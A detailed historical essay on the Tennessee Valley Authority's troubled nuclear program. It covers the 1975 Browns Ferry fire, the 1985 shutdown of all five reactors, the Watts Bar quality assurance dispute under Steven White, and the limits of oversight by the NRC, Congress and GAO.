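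These signs are not conclusive, since TVA eventually completed Watts Bar 2. A reviewer can test a deferral by asking the owner what levels of demand and cost to complete would lead it to restart construction, and by what date it will cancel the reactor if those conditions are not met.

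## How all five licensed reactors came to be shut down in 1985

TVA's board could leave an unfinished reactor on its books indefinitely, but it needed the NRC's permission to run a finished one. The NRC could withhold an operating license, forbid a restart or order a running plant to stop. By the end of August 1985 all five of TVA's licensed reactors were idle, although the NRC had not ordered any of them to shut down.

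### Inspections, fines and ratings

Utilities did most of the inspecting themselves. Each had to run a quality assurance program of documented inspections to show that its plants were built and maintained as designed. TVA also had a Nuclear Safety Review Staff, which reported directly to the board instead of to the managers who ran the plants.

The NRC checked samples of this work. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) explains that the NRC kept at least one inspector at every operating plant, and that inspectors judged the whole plant from the part they examined. The NRC usually sent only a notice for a minor violation, but it could impose a fine for a serious or repeated one, which from fiscal 1980 could reach $100,000 a day. It could also issue a legally binding order. From fiscal 1981 to 1986, the NRC found 12,170 violations nationwide and issued 16 enforcement orders, only some of which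 required a plant to stop.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC also began rating each plant in about ten areas, such as maintenance and security. A 1 meant superior performance, a 2 good, and a 3 acceptable but marginal. The scale had no failing grade, so a plant could score 3 in every area and keep running. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (January 1986) urged the NRC to set criteria that would require it to act on poor ratings, but by then TVA had no reactors running.

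### The fire of March 1975

TVA had a serious warning three weeks after its second reactor entered commercial service. On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry were sealing a hole where electrical cables passed through a wall of the reactor building. A candle they were using to check for drafts set fire to the polyurethane foam sealant. Joseph Talbert, a fire protection consultant, describes in Nuclear Engineering International how they beat the fire with a flashlight and stuffed rags into the hole. The local fire department arrived within an hour and a half, but plant staff thought water was too risky and did not let the firefighters use it until about seven in the evening. The firefighters then put the fire out in 45 minutes.

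The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including 628 that served safety equipment. A reactor has two separate sets of emergency equipment so that one set can fail without causing a disaster, but this fire disabled parts of both. Operators had to lower the pressure in the first reactor and cool it with a makeshift arrangement of pumps. The water above its fuel fell from about 16 feet to 4. If it had kept falling, the fuel could have melted.

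The NRC had opened only in January 1975, and its own review group attributed part of the problem to what regulators had not known. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) noted that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident when regulators licensed the plant. The NRC took more than five years after the fire to turn its lessons into a detailed regulation. It issued guidance in 1976 and 1977 and published the regulation in November 1980, according to its *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The regulation required plants to keep the cables of the two safety systems at least 20 feet apart or protect them with barriers.

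TVA was also slow. In August 1988 it told the NRC that Browns Ferry's fire protection system still did not fully comply with the 1975 edition of the applicable fire code.

Both reactors were out of service for about 18 months. Talbert puts the direct loss at $10 million and the indirect loss at $300 million to $500 million, much of it for replacement power. TVA had recently begun adjusting its rates monthly for the cost of fuel and purchased power, so it could pass much of this on to customers without a general rate increase. Staats (1977) found in *Examination of Financial Statements of the Tennessee Valley Authority* that TVA's net income rose by 22 percent in fiscal 1976, when neither reactor ran at all.

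### Four years of poor ratings

Between 1981 and 1985, the NRC rated Browns Ferry a 3 in more areas at each assessment than at the one before. The table draws on *Browns Ferry Unit 2*, a case history of that reactor's long outage.

| Date | Areas rated | Areas rated 3 | Which areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | 9 | 2 | Radiation protection, quality assurance |
| November 1982 | 8 | 4 | Operations, radiation protection, fire protection, quality assurance |
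| June 1983 | 10 | 5 | Operations, radiation protection, maintenance, security, quality assurance |
| June 1984 | 9 | 6 | The same five and the management of outages |
| September 1985 | 10 | 7 | Operations, maintenance, equipment testing, fire protection, security, quality assurance, licensing |

Browns Ferry got 3s for 52 percent of its ratings over these five assessments. None of the ten other boiling water plants in the case history's comparison had more than 29 percent. Browns Ferry got a 3 in quality assurance every time, which was especially worrying because the NRC relied on the utility's own inspections for everything its inspectors could not examine.

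Between 1981 and 1984 the NRC recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry and fined TVA $413,000, or about $630 per violation. From January 1983 to February 1984 it held 13 enforcement conferences with TVA about the plant. GAO reports that NRC staff criticised TVA for failing to find the causes of its problems and for giving key jobs to people with little experience running reactors.

TVA's managers also knew about the problems. In January 1984 the plant manager complained to a superior that TVA had answered each deficiency with more paperwork and reviews, until it had "such a perfect paper program" that workers could not carry it out. TVA drew up an improvement program that year, and in July the NRC ordered TVA to complete it. In September TVA's own safety review staff published a survey of engineers at the plant. The engineers expected managers to return to "the old way of doing business" once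 they had satisfied the NRC. They also said one emergency cooling system was so unreliable that they were afraid to test it in case it broke.

The emergency diesel generators show how little an NRC finding could achieve. These generators power the safety systems if the plant loses outside power. In July 1984 the NRC cited TVA for not maintaining them properly, and TVA promised to correct this by 5 October but did not. Almost a year after that deadline, TVA declared all eight generators inoperable, partly because it had never done the inspections the manufacturer recommended after 3, 6 and 12 years of service.

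### Browns Ferry in March, Sequoyah in August

Charles Dean, then TVA's chairman, said under oath that four of the five reactors were running at the start of 1985 and that the board thought it was in "pretty good shape" (NRC, *Investigative Interview of Charles Dean*, 1987).

- **Browns Ferry 2** was the exception. TVA had shut it down on 15 September 1984 to refuel it, and expected a normal outage.
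- **Browns Ferry 3** had serious incidents in October 1984 and February 1985. Dean recalled that the trouble at the plant that spring involved water levels and instruments that did not record properly.
- **Browns Ferry 1** stopped as part of a decision about the whole plant. On 19 March 1985 TVA announced that it would keep all three reactors shut until it had corrected the weaknesses in how it ran them.
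- **Sequoyah 2** began shutting down on 21 August, and **Sequoyah 1** the next day.

Sequoyah shut down because TVA lacked proof that the plant's electrical equipment would work in an accident. A cable or sensor can work for years in normal conditions and then fail in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. A utility therefore needs test records and analysis, known as environmental qualification, to show that each item would survive.

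An NRC rule on environmental qualification took effect in March 1985. In July TVA sent the NRC two letters identifying Sequoyah components that it said were qualified. Lochbaum (2011), in *Fission Stories #44*, reports that the NRC had told TVA that Sequoyah would be among the first plants it audited under the rule, and that TVA hired an independent company, WESTEC Services, to check the plant beforehand. But WESTEC was not satisfied with TVA's records. Hugh Parris, who ran the nuclear program, then told the board that he was closing the plant until TVA had fixed them.

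Parris (1985) told the NRC in a letter on 27 August that TVA would keep both reactors shut until it had verified that they complied with the rule. WESTEC had not finished its review, and TVA did not yet know whether any of the equipment would fail.

### Were the shutdowns voluntary?

The trade publication NS Energy says TVA closed its reactors voluntarily. Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, puts that word in quotation marks.

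TVA made the shutdown decisions itself. According to GAO, the NRC usually began by discussing a serious problem with the utility. If the utility would not act, the NRC could order it to show why the plant should stay open, and could then order a shutdown. The NRC never sent TVA a show-cause order for Browns Ferry.

At Sequoyah, however, TVA had little choice but to shut the reactors down, and it probably decided only the timing. The federal safety rule was in force, NRC auditors were coming, and TVA now had reason to doubt what it had told the NRC in July. If it had kept the reactors running, it would have done so knowing that it could not show they complied.

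The evidence that TVA was forced to shut down is weaker for Browns Ferry. Lochbaum points to the plant's seven ratings of 3, but the NRC issued those in September 1985, six months after TVA stopped the plant. Before the shutdown, the NRC had let Browns Ferry run through four years of poor ratings, and its commissioners disagreed about when a plant was dangerous enough to close. At a House hearing in May 1986, one of them, James Asselstine, said the NRC should have closed a plant in Ohio before its equipment failed in June 1985. Another, Lando Zech, said he knew of no incident at any American reactor that year that had posed an undue risk. TVA might have been able to run Browns Ferry for some time longer if it had wanted to.

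In September 1985 the NRC wrote that the improvement program at Browns Ferry had been ineffective, and demanded a new plan for all of TVA's nuclear plants. Its reviews had found "significant and continuing weaknesses" at TVA. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1989) assessed TVA's plans for resolving the problems that prevented Browns Ferry 2 from restarting. The commissioners approved the restart in May 1991, more than six years after TVA had announced that the plant would stay shut.

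While the reactors were running, the NRC had to find enough evidence to justify stopping them, and its commissioners had to agree that it was enough. The NRC became a much stronger check after the shutdown, because the reactors then stayed idle until TVA supplied the evidence to justify restarting them.

### What the workers at Watts Bar reported

The same was true at Watts Bar, where TVA did not yet have an operating license. In February 1985 TVA certified that the first reactor there was ready for one, apart from a long list of unfinished items. Meanwhile, workers were telephoning the NRC to say that parts of the plant were defective. On Parris's recommendation, TVA hired an outside contractor, QTC, to interview employees in confidence.

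Brian Dumaine reported in Fortune in October 1986 that hundreds of workers had identified 1,700 possible safety and operating problems at Watts Bar alone. TVA eventually had more than 5,000 concerns to resolve. The total was so high partly because one worker could raise several concerns, and because interviewers sought out complaints instead of waiting for workers to come forward. Many workers also distrusted the usual channels. In a later survey of TVA's nuclear workers, as many as 75 percent said they lacked confidence in management. Each concern was an allegation that TVA still had to investigate, not a confirmed defect, but TVA was unlikely to get a license while thousands remained open.

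The workers' complaints included bad welding and poor inspection. One dispute about welds had begun before QTC arrived. In March 1984 Howard Haston, an inspector from the insurance firm Hartford Steam Boiler, found that TVA had not tested welds on important steam and water pipes. Workers had already installed 56 of the pipes, which made testing expensive, and TVA proposed to use them as they were. Haston refused to approve this. TVA managers complained to his employer, and he eventually signed, noting that he did so on his supervisor's instructions. Dumaine reports that a TVA manager later warned the firm that it might lose its inspection contract. The firm said it had done nothing wrong, and TVA would not discuss the matter.

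Two members of TVA's safety review staff looked into the pressure on inspectors. One of them, Jerry Smith, received death threats. He told the board about anonymous calls reporting the pressure, but according to Dumaine, the board did nothing for months, until an extortion letter in August 1985 threatened to publicise the welding problems. Smith and his colleague Mansour Guity complained to the Labor Department that managers had harassed them for raising safety issues. The department ruled in their favour in August 1986, and TVA agreed to give them comparable jobs. Both were nuclear engineers, but TVA offered Guity a transfer to its coal plants and assigned Smith to its equal opportunity office.

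The review staff also stopped reporting directly to the board. In January 1986, a month after some of its members told Asselstine that Watts Bar did not meet the NRC's quality assurance rules, TVA placed the staff under its new nuclear manager, Steven White, whose program the staff was meant to check.

### Replacement power and the limits of the NRC's role

Dumaine put the cost of buying power to replace the idle reactors' output at $1 million a day. At that rate, TVA's fines at Browns Ferry for 1981 to 1984 equalled about ten hours of replacement power. The fines gave TVA little financial reason to fix the plant, and the cost of an outage gave it a strong reason to keep the plant running.

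Customers paid for the replacement power. Dumaine reported that the shutdowns had already raised the cost of TVA's electricity by 10 percent, and more increases were likely. In July 1986 TVA's staff proposed another increase for October. TVA's directors set the rate, though a local ratepayers' group could object. *TVA rate increase* (Simmons 1986) reports that one director, John Waters, resisted the proposal because he wanted to keep any increase below 10 percent. A member of the ratepayers' group told Simmons that everyone had expected the repairs to be expensive.

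The NRC had no say in this either. It could keep Browns Ferry closed until TVA replaced cables, checked pipe supports and retrained operators, and each requirement added to TVA's costs, but its safety reviews did not cover need, cost or debt. GAO later named the shutdowns, along with construction delays and cost overruns, as a main cause of TVA's financial trouble. Demand was so far below TVA's old forecasts that there was good reason to ask whether all five reactors were worth repairing, but only TVA's board was required to consider that question.

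## Recovering the nuclear program under Steven White and after

At the end of 1985 TVA had five idle reactors, an unlicensed plant at Watts Bar and thousands of complaints from its own workers. The NRC wanted a plan for correcting the whole nuclear program. In January 1986 TVA's board brought in Steven White, a retired admiral from the Navy's nuclear program, to run all of TVA's nuclear work.

The board had reason to want one person in control. When TVA later reviewed its workers' complaints, it found that lines of authority in the nuclear program before 1986 were seldom clear and often shifted. White had already seen some of this in autumn 1985, when he visited TVA with a team from Stone & Webster, an engineering firm. He told NRC investigators in 1987 that he had concentrated on management during the visit and was still learning how the commercial industry worked.

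Charles Dean, TVA's chairman, explained White's appointment to the NRC's commissioners in March 1986. According to the transcript, *Briefing by TVA on Status, Plans and Activities* (NRC, 1986), the board had promised White whatever authority and resources he needed. Dean called the step "absolutely unprecedented".

### A federal manager on a contractor's payroll

By law, no regular TVA employee could earn more than a director, which in 1986 meant $72,300 a year. White therefore did not join TVA's payroll. Stone & Webster supplied him and billed TVA $29,600 a month, or $355,200 a year, almost five times the cap.

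GAO reported in October 1986 that TVA had filled 25 other management posts the same way that year. These "loaned employees" stayed on their own companies' payrolls but supervised TVA staff and made management decisions. All 26 managers together cost about $5.7 million a year at the billed rates, which could include overheads and profit. TVA was spending that much on replacement power every six days, so bringing the restarts forward by a week would have saved more than the managers cost in a year.

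The pay cap was a real obstacle. GAO found that eight private utilities paid the executives in charge of their power or nuclear operations an average of $138,040, nearly twice what TVA could legally offer. But White cost TVA more than two and a half times that average. GAO cautioned that the jobs might not be comparable, especially since all of TVA's reactors were shut down.

The stronger objection was that some of these managers worked for companies that did business with TVA. Stone & Webster supplied White and seven others, including the directors of nuclear engineering and quality assurance. A General Electric employee was the project engineer at Browns Ferry, which had General Electric reactors, and a Westinghouse employee ran the Watts Bar site, which had Westinghouse reactors. A manager on loan might have to decide whether his employer's equipment was at fault, or whether TVA should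 buy more of its services.

Stone & Webster was looking for more work. Just before White started, it wrote to TVA offering to help establish confidence in quality assurance at Watts Bar. NRC investigators also obtained a document from the firm listing "opportunities" for its involvement at TVA. White said he did not recall seeing either document before, and that he had refused to take part in marketing.

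GAO had also concluded in June 1986 that TVA was misusing a personal services contract, under which a federal body directs a contractor's worker as if he were its own employee. GAO believed the arrangement circumvented the pay cap. TVA replied that the cap did not apply because White was not a "regular" employee. This position was difficult to defend because White had to work under TVA's direction to run a federal office, and GAO considered him an employee because of that control.

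GAO's opinion was only advisory, and three months later TVA was still using all 26 managers. TVA's general counsel, Herbert Sanger, had told the NRC's commissioners in March that he had no doubt the contracts were legal, but in June he testified to TVA's inspector general that their legality was questionable and that problems had arisen almost from the start. According to an NRC investigation, Sanger said he had warned the board about possible conflicts of interest, but only one director, Richard Freeman, agreed with him. Sanger then referred the matter to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules for federal officials.

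That office raised conflict-of-interest issues, and White took leave in autumn 1986 while TVA tried to resolve them. C. C. Mason ran the nuclear program in his absence. White returned and was still in charge in June 1988, but by the end of that year he had left and Oliver Kingsley had replaced him.

### The question about Watts Bar

White had inherited a dispute about whether TVA had built Watts Bar properly. Appendix B of the NRC's reactor regulations sets out what a quality assurance program must do, from controlling designs to correcting defects. Even if a plant is safe, its owner cannot prove it without meeting these requirements.

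On 19 December 1985 TVA's Nuclear Safety Review Staff briefed James Asselstine, an NRC commissioner, on 11 areas of concern at Watts Bar. They said that they could not determine the quality of the welding or electrical cables, that records were poor and that inspectors lacked independence. On their last slide they wrote that the plant was not meeting Appendix B. The staff's director, Kermit Whitt, said that this was not necessarily TVA's position.

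On 3 January 1986 the NRC asked TVA to state under oath whether Watts Bar met the requirements. TVA's staff drafted several answers. In one, they admitted that the plant was "not currently" meeting the criteria in some cases. In another, they admitted deficiencies but said the plant complied because TVA's quality program existed to find and correct them.

White's final answer of 20 March was closer to the second draft. He wrote that TVA had identified problems and had fixed or would fix them, but that there had been "no pervasive breakdown" of quality assurance and the overall program complied with Appendix B. He also promised further checks and said he would stop work if necessary.

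A reasonable argument supported this answer. Appendix B requires a utility to find and correct defects, which assumes that there will be some. An earlier draft of White's letter cited a 1983 ruling on California's Diablo Canyon plant, in which an NRC appeal board held that a plant could be licensed without perfect construction. On this view, a long list of defects might even show that the program was working.

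But a program can comply on paper and still fail to correct defects. Asselstine told Congress that Appendix B required TVA to find deviations promptly, and that TVA's inability to show that its plants were safe was a sign it had not complied. In December 1986 staff of the House Interior Committee pointed out that the NRC had not asked whether there had been a "pervasive" breakdown. White's letter gave no standard for what would count as one.

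White's answer was weakest on welding. Howard Haston, the insurance inspector, had already alleged that he was pressed into accepting untested pipe welds, though his employer denied wrongdoing. An attachment to White's letter said that internal and outside reviewers had found the whole welding program in compliance. But in June, a TVA official working on the welding review told the NRC that TVA was not yet certifying that it had met its commitments.

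James Taylor, the NRC's director of inspection and enforcement, told a House hearing in October that he had no doubt TVA had failed to meet Appendix B in structural welding. He would not have given White's answer, but suggested White might have been new to the rule. In November Mason, then running the program, said TVA would not have been in its current situation if its quality assurance departments had been effective over the previous five years.

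### Did the letter mislead the NRC?

On 5 June 1986 White sent the NRC a second letter to clarify the first. He wrote that he had assembled a group of outsiders with extensive experience in nuclear quality assurance to help answer the original question. In December the NRC opened an investigation into whether TVA had misled it.

Investigators questioned White on three days in 1987. He said the board had agreed to the March letter. They also asked Whitt, the review staff's director, why he had concurred only with qualifications. One reviewer testified that he had spent about ten days discussing the staff's concerns with people at Watts Bar and examining the evidence. TVA had therefore checked the allegations before answering, but ten days was too short to establish the plant's condition.

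The NRC sent its findings to the Justice Department for possible criminal prosecution. The Tennessean, a Nashville newspaper, reported that three former senior NRC officials who had helped oversee TVA's recovery said White's letter had not misled regulators. Dean said this showed the investigation was incomplete and called its fairness into question.

The officials' view was relevant because a statement can be wrong without misleading anyone. The NRC knew of the safety staff's allegations before White answered, and it had inspectors at the plant. It could therefore recognise his letter as TVA's side of a known dispute, whether or not his claim of compliance was correct.

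In October 1988 the NRC cited TVA for a violation over the June letter, but not the March one. The agency found that White had made a statement about experts from outside TVA with careless disregard for the truth, and that his testimony was false. TVA agreed to review how it prepared its submissions to the NRC. The NRC later restated the violation but required no further reply or corrective action.

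Events at Watts Bar supported the safety staff. Three weeks after White's March letter, TVA withdrew its 1985 certification that the first reactor was essentially complete. The NRC had investigated whether that certification was false but did not cite TVA, because it had not found the error wilful. TVA eventually replaced hundreds of miles of the cable whose quality the staff had said they could not determine.

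### What happened to the safety staff

TVA created the Nuclear Safety Review Staff in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to check the nuclear program independently. The board put the staff under White in January 1986, saying he could "force" managers to act on the staff's findings. This reasoning had some basis, since GAO reported that a consultant hired to advise White had found the staff technically capable but unable to get managers to act.

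White moved the Nuclear Safety Review Staff from the board's headquarters in Knoxville to his own in Chattanooga, renamed it the Nuclear Manager's Review Group and planned to cut its professional staff from 35 to 28. The group could examine only subjects he approved, and it made recommendations only when he asked. It also stopped investigating workers' safety concerns. A separate program that reported to White took over those investigations.

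This probably made it easier to get repairs done, but it left the board without its own source of advice on whether White was right. GAO said it was too early to tell how the change would affect the group's independence.

Several members of the old staff had complained to the Labor Department that managers had harassed them. When the department's investigators upheld complaints, TVA appealed. Asselstine asked White why an employee who had already convinced the department should have to prove his case again.

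Sanger told the commissioners that TVA needed to appeal to get the facts. NRC's *Notice of Violation* of February 1990 called that explanation deliberately false, because Sanger had not disclosed his main reason, his belief that the investigators were biased. He had also failed to mention that his own office had found substantial evidence against individual supervisors. The notice cited a second false statement, about whether his office would share its evidence with TVA's inspector general. TVA's general manager recalled Sanger refusing to hand over that evidence during the appeals, but said he had never heard Sanger tell the inspector general not to investigate.

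The NRC did not find enough evidence that White had intentionally misled it about these cases. White said he had at first followed Sanger's advice to appeal, but came to think the investigators were fair. He settled one complaint himself and then received anonymous hate mail from people within TVA.

### Restarting the five reactors

TVA set out the repairs in a Nuclear Performance Plan, with one volume for the organisation and separate volumes for the plants. Much of the work was finding out what TVA had built. If the records for a weld or cable were missing, engineers had to inspect it, test it or calculate whether it was strong enough. If none of that gave a clear answer, they might have to replace it even if it was sound.

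According to the House staff, TVA's $20 million welding program at Watts Bar was meant to show that the welds were suitable for service, not that workers had made them as TVA had promised in its license application. This could avoid a lot of unnecessary rework, but it required the NRC to accept new evidence in place of assurance that TVA had kept its promise.

Sequoyah came first because its main problem was the paperwork for its electrical equipment. In April and May 1987, White's office sent a team to check whether the plant was ready (TVA, *Corporate Operational Readiness Review*, 1988). The first reactor there restarted a year later.

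| Reactor | Stopped | Restarted | Time idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah 2 | August 1985 | May 1988 | 2 years 9 months |
| Sequoyah 1 | August 1985 | November 1988 | 3 years 3 months |
| Browns Ferry 2 | September 1984 | May 1991 | 6 years 8 months |
| Browns Ferry 3 | March 1985 | November 1995 | 10 years 8 months |
| Browns Ferry 1 | March 1985 | May 2007 | 22 years 2 months |

The five reactors were idle for a combined total of about 45 years. TVA concentrated on one Browns Ferry reactor at a time, which let its staff apply what they learned from each reactor to the next, but the others earned nothing in the meantime.

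The later restarts were expensive. By 1994 TVA had spent, or still expected to spend, about $1.7 billion on restarting Browns Ferry 3, counting from late 1990. In 2002 the board decided to restart Browns Ferry 1, which cost about $1.8 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that was slightly more than TVA had expected in 1966 to pay for two new reactors.

### Watts Bar 1

TVA had started building Watts Bar 1 in 1973, at a first estimated cost of $370 million. Before the shutdown, it had moved the expected completion date from 1980 to 1982 and then to 1985. The certification TVA made that February would normally have led to an operating license within months. Instead, TVA spent another decade inspecting and rebuilding parts of the plant.

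Poor quality assurance is much more expensive to correct once a plant is built. An inspector can check a cable in minutes before a wall goes up, but afterward workers may have to open the wall, remove other equipment to reach the cable, and test everything they disturbed.

The NRC let TVA load fuel in November 1995 and gave it a full-power license in February 1996. The reactor entered commercial service that May, 23 years after construction began. It cost about $6.8 billion, 18 times the first estimate. Consumer prices in 1995 were about 3.4 times their 1973 level, so inflation alone would have raised the estimate to less than $1.3 billion.

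The licensing process worked as intended, since TVA could not run the reactor until it had dealt with the defects. But as with the restarts, the NRC had no say over the cost.

### How much improved

White gave the nuclear program a clear chain of command, and he took complaints about managers more seriously. He told the NRC in March 1986 that he had suspended one supervisor for three days and another for two weeks after they made threatening remarks during an investigation. He also said he was trying to change a culture that might be as old as TVA.

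The restarted reactors performed well above the fleet's poor lifetime average. White deserves part of the credit, particularly for Sequoyah, but Browns Ferry 2 did not restart until two and a half years after he left. The NRC also helped by refusing to let the reactors run until TVA had fixed them.

Some of the old weaknesses remained. On 9 March 1988, as TVA prepared Sequoyah 2 for its restart, two emergency cooling systems were out of service at once. The NRC proposed a fine, according to TVA's *Response to NRC Inspection Report Number 50-328/88-20*. The next winter, NRC inspectors at Sequoyah found that TVA had violated the rule on correcting defects, the part of Appendix B at the centre of the Watts Bar dispute.

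TVA also had trouble with staff skills. In 1993 it tested its chemistry technicians, who help control corrosion by monitoring the water in a reactor's pipes. Average scores at its three operating facilities ranged from 26 to 42 percent, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, an advocacy group critical of the NRC. In 1996, ten years after White promised to punish managers who harassed their staff, the NRC proposed to fine TVA over its treatment of an employee named Jocher.

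## What Congress, the auditors and the inspector general did

The NRC could keep a reactor shut until TVA fixed it, but congressional committees, GAO and, from 1986, TVA's inspector general could only advise. Advice can stop a bad project if it comes early enough and reaches someone who can act on it. These advisers often understood TVA's problems well, but they mostly started examining the reactors after TVA had ordered them, and the people who could act on their advice seldom did.

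### Hearings after the controversy

By GAO's count, Congress held comprehensive hearings on TVA in 1938, 1948, 1958 and 1975. TVA ordered all 17 of its reactors between 1958 and 1975. Committees examined its requests for a higher bond ceiling in those years, but they mostly asked whether the region would otherwise run short of power. Serious questions about TVA's building plans came up at the 1979 hearings on doubling the ceiling, but neither the House nor the Senate report mentioned the controversy.

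No law required regular hearings on the power program. Appropriations subcommittees saw TVA every year, but they voted only on the money it got from the Treasury, which in fiscal 1983 was less than 3 percent of its proposed budget. The power program made up the rest. A committee that wanted to ask about reactors had to find time for a hearing that led to no vote, which was easiest to justify when constituents were angry. TVA's staff were frustrated that each hearing tended to deal with a single dispute, and they suggested regular hearings at which the board could explain its plans.

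Senator Sasser's hearings followed this pattern. He held one in Knoxville in February 1979 after GAO criticised TVA's forecasts, and another in December 1980, partly because TVA had raised its rates by 13 percent three months earlier. The Senate Appropriations Committee's record lists him as the only senator present at the second. He put much information on the record, including the cost of keeping or cancelling particular reactors, but he could not make the board choose among them. Even without changing anything, the hearing could make the program look well supervised. Freeman welcomed it, saying the record might do more than TVA itself could to assure people that TVA was "on the right track".

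The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works got more visible results. In March 1981 it recommended that TVA re-examine its forecasts, allow more time for comments on rate increases and hire an outside firm to audit its operations. TVA concluded that its forecasts were too high, and in January 1982 it asked Congress and the public how to change the construction program. The board then deferred three more reactors. It also agreed to extend the comment period on rates from two weeks to as many as six. Demand was falling, so the board might have deferred the reactors without the hearing, but TVA's staff told GAO that they took such recommendations seriously.

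In 1986, during the shutdown, House members questioned TVA and the NRC closely on subjects including the disputed welding at Watts Bar. Four members, including John Dingell and Edward Markey, also asked GAO how thoroughly the NRC had investigated an allegedly improper discussion between its executive director and a TVA official. These members could press the NRC, which could refuse TVA a license, but Sasser had no similar body to press about cost.

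The House hearing of March 1994 led to GAO's review of TVA's debt 17 months later, when TVA had long since spent most of the money. The coming review may have encouraged TVA to promise in December 1994 to stay below its debt ceiling, though TVA was also running out of room to borrow.

### What members from the region stood to gain

Members of Congress from TVA's region had the most reason to watch it, but they also had reasons to support its reactors. A reactor brought years of construction work to a district and was expected to supply power that might attract employers. Because TVA borrowed the money, customers paid much of the cost later. Members from other regions had little reason to study plants that their constituents' taxes were not funding.

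Members from the region also held important committee seats. Joe Evins of Tennessee chaired the House Appropriations subcommittee that held hearings on TVA's fiscal 1977 budget, and two of its other seven members came from Mississippi and Alabama (House Committee on Appropriations, *Public Works for Water and Power Development and Energy Research Appropriation Bill*).

Even Sasser wanted TVA to build for growth, though he and Freeman disagreed about how much capacity that required. In December 1980 Freeman quoted Sasser's remark from Knoxville that the region needed "the energy to expand our economy".

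Members of Congress became more critical as the debt grew. GAO lists ten members as requesters of its 1995 report, and seven of them represented Tennessee, Alabama or Mississippi. One of the seven, Bob Clement, had been a TVA director and had appeared with Freeman at the 1980 hearing. But regional support for TVA remained strong. According to the Economic Policy Institute, when the federal government suggested selling TVA in the 2010s, conservative lawmakers from the region, TVA's distributors and its unions all opposed the sale.

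### GAO moves from the accounts to the reactors

GAO had audited TVA's accounts since 1933. From 1960 it relied on an accounting firm that TVA hired, and checked the firm's work. GAO's *Triennial Assessment of the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1983) reports that the auditors consistently found good accounting and sound financial controls through 1976. These audits tested whether TVA recorded its spending properly, so TVA could pass them even if it built reactors that nobody needed.

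GAO shifted most of its work on TVA to the agency's programs in fiscal 1977, after TVA had ordered all its reactors. It then divided its attention between the nuclear plants and other subjects. *Triennial Assessment of the Tennessee Valley Authority*, which covers fiscal 1977 to 1979, also discusses power production at dams, computer equipment, collective bargaining and the benefit-cost study for the Tellico Dam.

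In 1982, at Sasser's request, GAO compared TVA with private utilities and two other federal bodies. One of these, the Bonneville Power Administration, sold power from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest and, like TVA, was self-financing. But the Department of Energy, the President's budget office and Congress had all changed its budget. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had to approve its rates, and courts could review them. Under a 1980 law, a council appointed by the region's governors wrote the long-term power plan, and Bonneville needed Congress's approval to acquire more than 50 megawatts from a source outside that plan. Each of TVA's reactors was more than 20 times that size.

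GAO concluded that no other utility or federal power body had a board as autonomous as TVA's. Private utilities answered to state commissions, federal regulators and shareholders. The Treasury had to buy the debt of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980, within five days and without analysing its finances. But Congress had to approve the corporation's strategic plan, and its later spending had to follow that plan.

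### The options of 1982

GAO described several ways to increase oversight.

| Option | Drawback GAO saw |
|---|---|
| Regular congressional hearings | Congress might start managing TVA |
| A full review of the power budget by the President's budget office | The board could lose flexibility, and the office might need more staff |
| Federal approval of TVA's rates | The board would be less responsible for its finances, and rates might not cover costs |
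| Published reasons for major decisions | The board would still have the final say |
| A long-term plan written by the board | None given |
| Sending construction plans to Congress 90 days before new projects start | None given |
| A regional planning council | It might reject plants that TVA wanted for economic growth |
| More policy guidance in the TVA Act | None given; GAO did not regard this as interference |
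| A lower bond ceiling | None given, though TVA's boards had always wanted room for inflation and surprises |

Several of these options would have given outsiders more information without letting them refuse anything. GAO worried that the boldest option, the regional council, would limit growth, but TVA's forecasts were falling every year, and a council willing to reject a plant could have saved customers money. GAO also recognised that the public might trust the council's forecasts more than TVA's, because it sometimes saw TVA's executives as having a stake in expansion.

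GAO had deliberately chosen options that would disturb the board's authority as little as possible, and it had agreed with Sasser's staff not to recommend any of them. At another hearing that April, Peach (1982) told Sasser that a comprehensive review would also consider changing TVA's internal structure, but that GAO had not had time. A year later, neither Congress nor TVA was actively considering any of the options.

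The Southern States Energy Board, an interstate body of governors and legislators, published proposals for TVA in 1987, but it too could only advise. Congress kept the three-director board until 2004. Such advice continues in ACORE's *Recommendations for Reducing Costs and Improving Reliability for Tennessee Valley Authority Customers* (2025), which offers Congress a "menu of options" and urges it to require significant management reforms if it raises TVA's borrowing limit.

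### What happened to GAO's advice

In 1983 GAO advised Congress to lower TVA's bond ceiling if it wanted to keep reviewing TVA every four to seven years. TVA had cut its construction program so much that GAO expected it would probably not need a higher limit until about 2000. That estimate was a good one, since at its average pace of borrowing from 1983 to 1994, TVA would have reached the $30 billion ceiling in 1999. But GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, noting that Congress had not made it a high priority and seemed unlikely to do so. Members would have had to confront TVA and its supporters to secure a review that might be years away, and they faced no consequence for letting the matter drop.

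The table shows GAO's main recommendations from 1978 to 1983. The first three come from Staats and the fourth from GAO's review of TVA's construction estimates.

| Date | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1978 | TVA should prepare several forecasts instead of one | TVA adopted low, medium and high forecasts |
| November 1978 | TVA should give the President and Congress a plan covering at least 25 years | TVA had not released one by March 1982 |
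| November 1978 | Congress should require TVA to favour conservation and renewable energy and involve the public in planning | Congress was not actively considering this in 1983 |
| March 1979 | TVA should reassess its reserve requirements | TVA adopted a standard that called for large reserves |
| August 1981 | TVA should manage its coal purchases better | TVA at first declined to carry out all the advice, but by April 1983 its changes had saved or avoided over $770 million |
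| March 1982 | TVA's internal auditors should plan their work each year and follow up their findings | GAO recorded this as implemented |
| 1982 | Congress should oversee TVA's nuclear fuel leasing, and TVA should study its costs | GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented |
| April 1983 | TVA should protect its equipment, after failing to locate 41 percent of tagged items in an inventory | GAO recorded this as implemented |
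| April 1983 | Congress should lower the bond ceiling if it wanted regular reviews | Not implemented |

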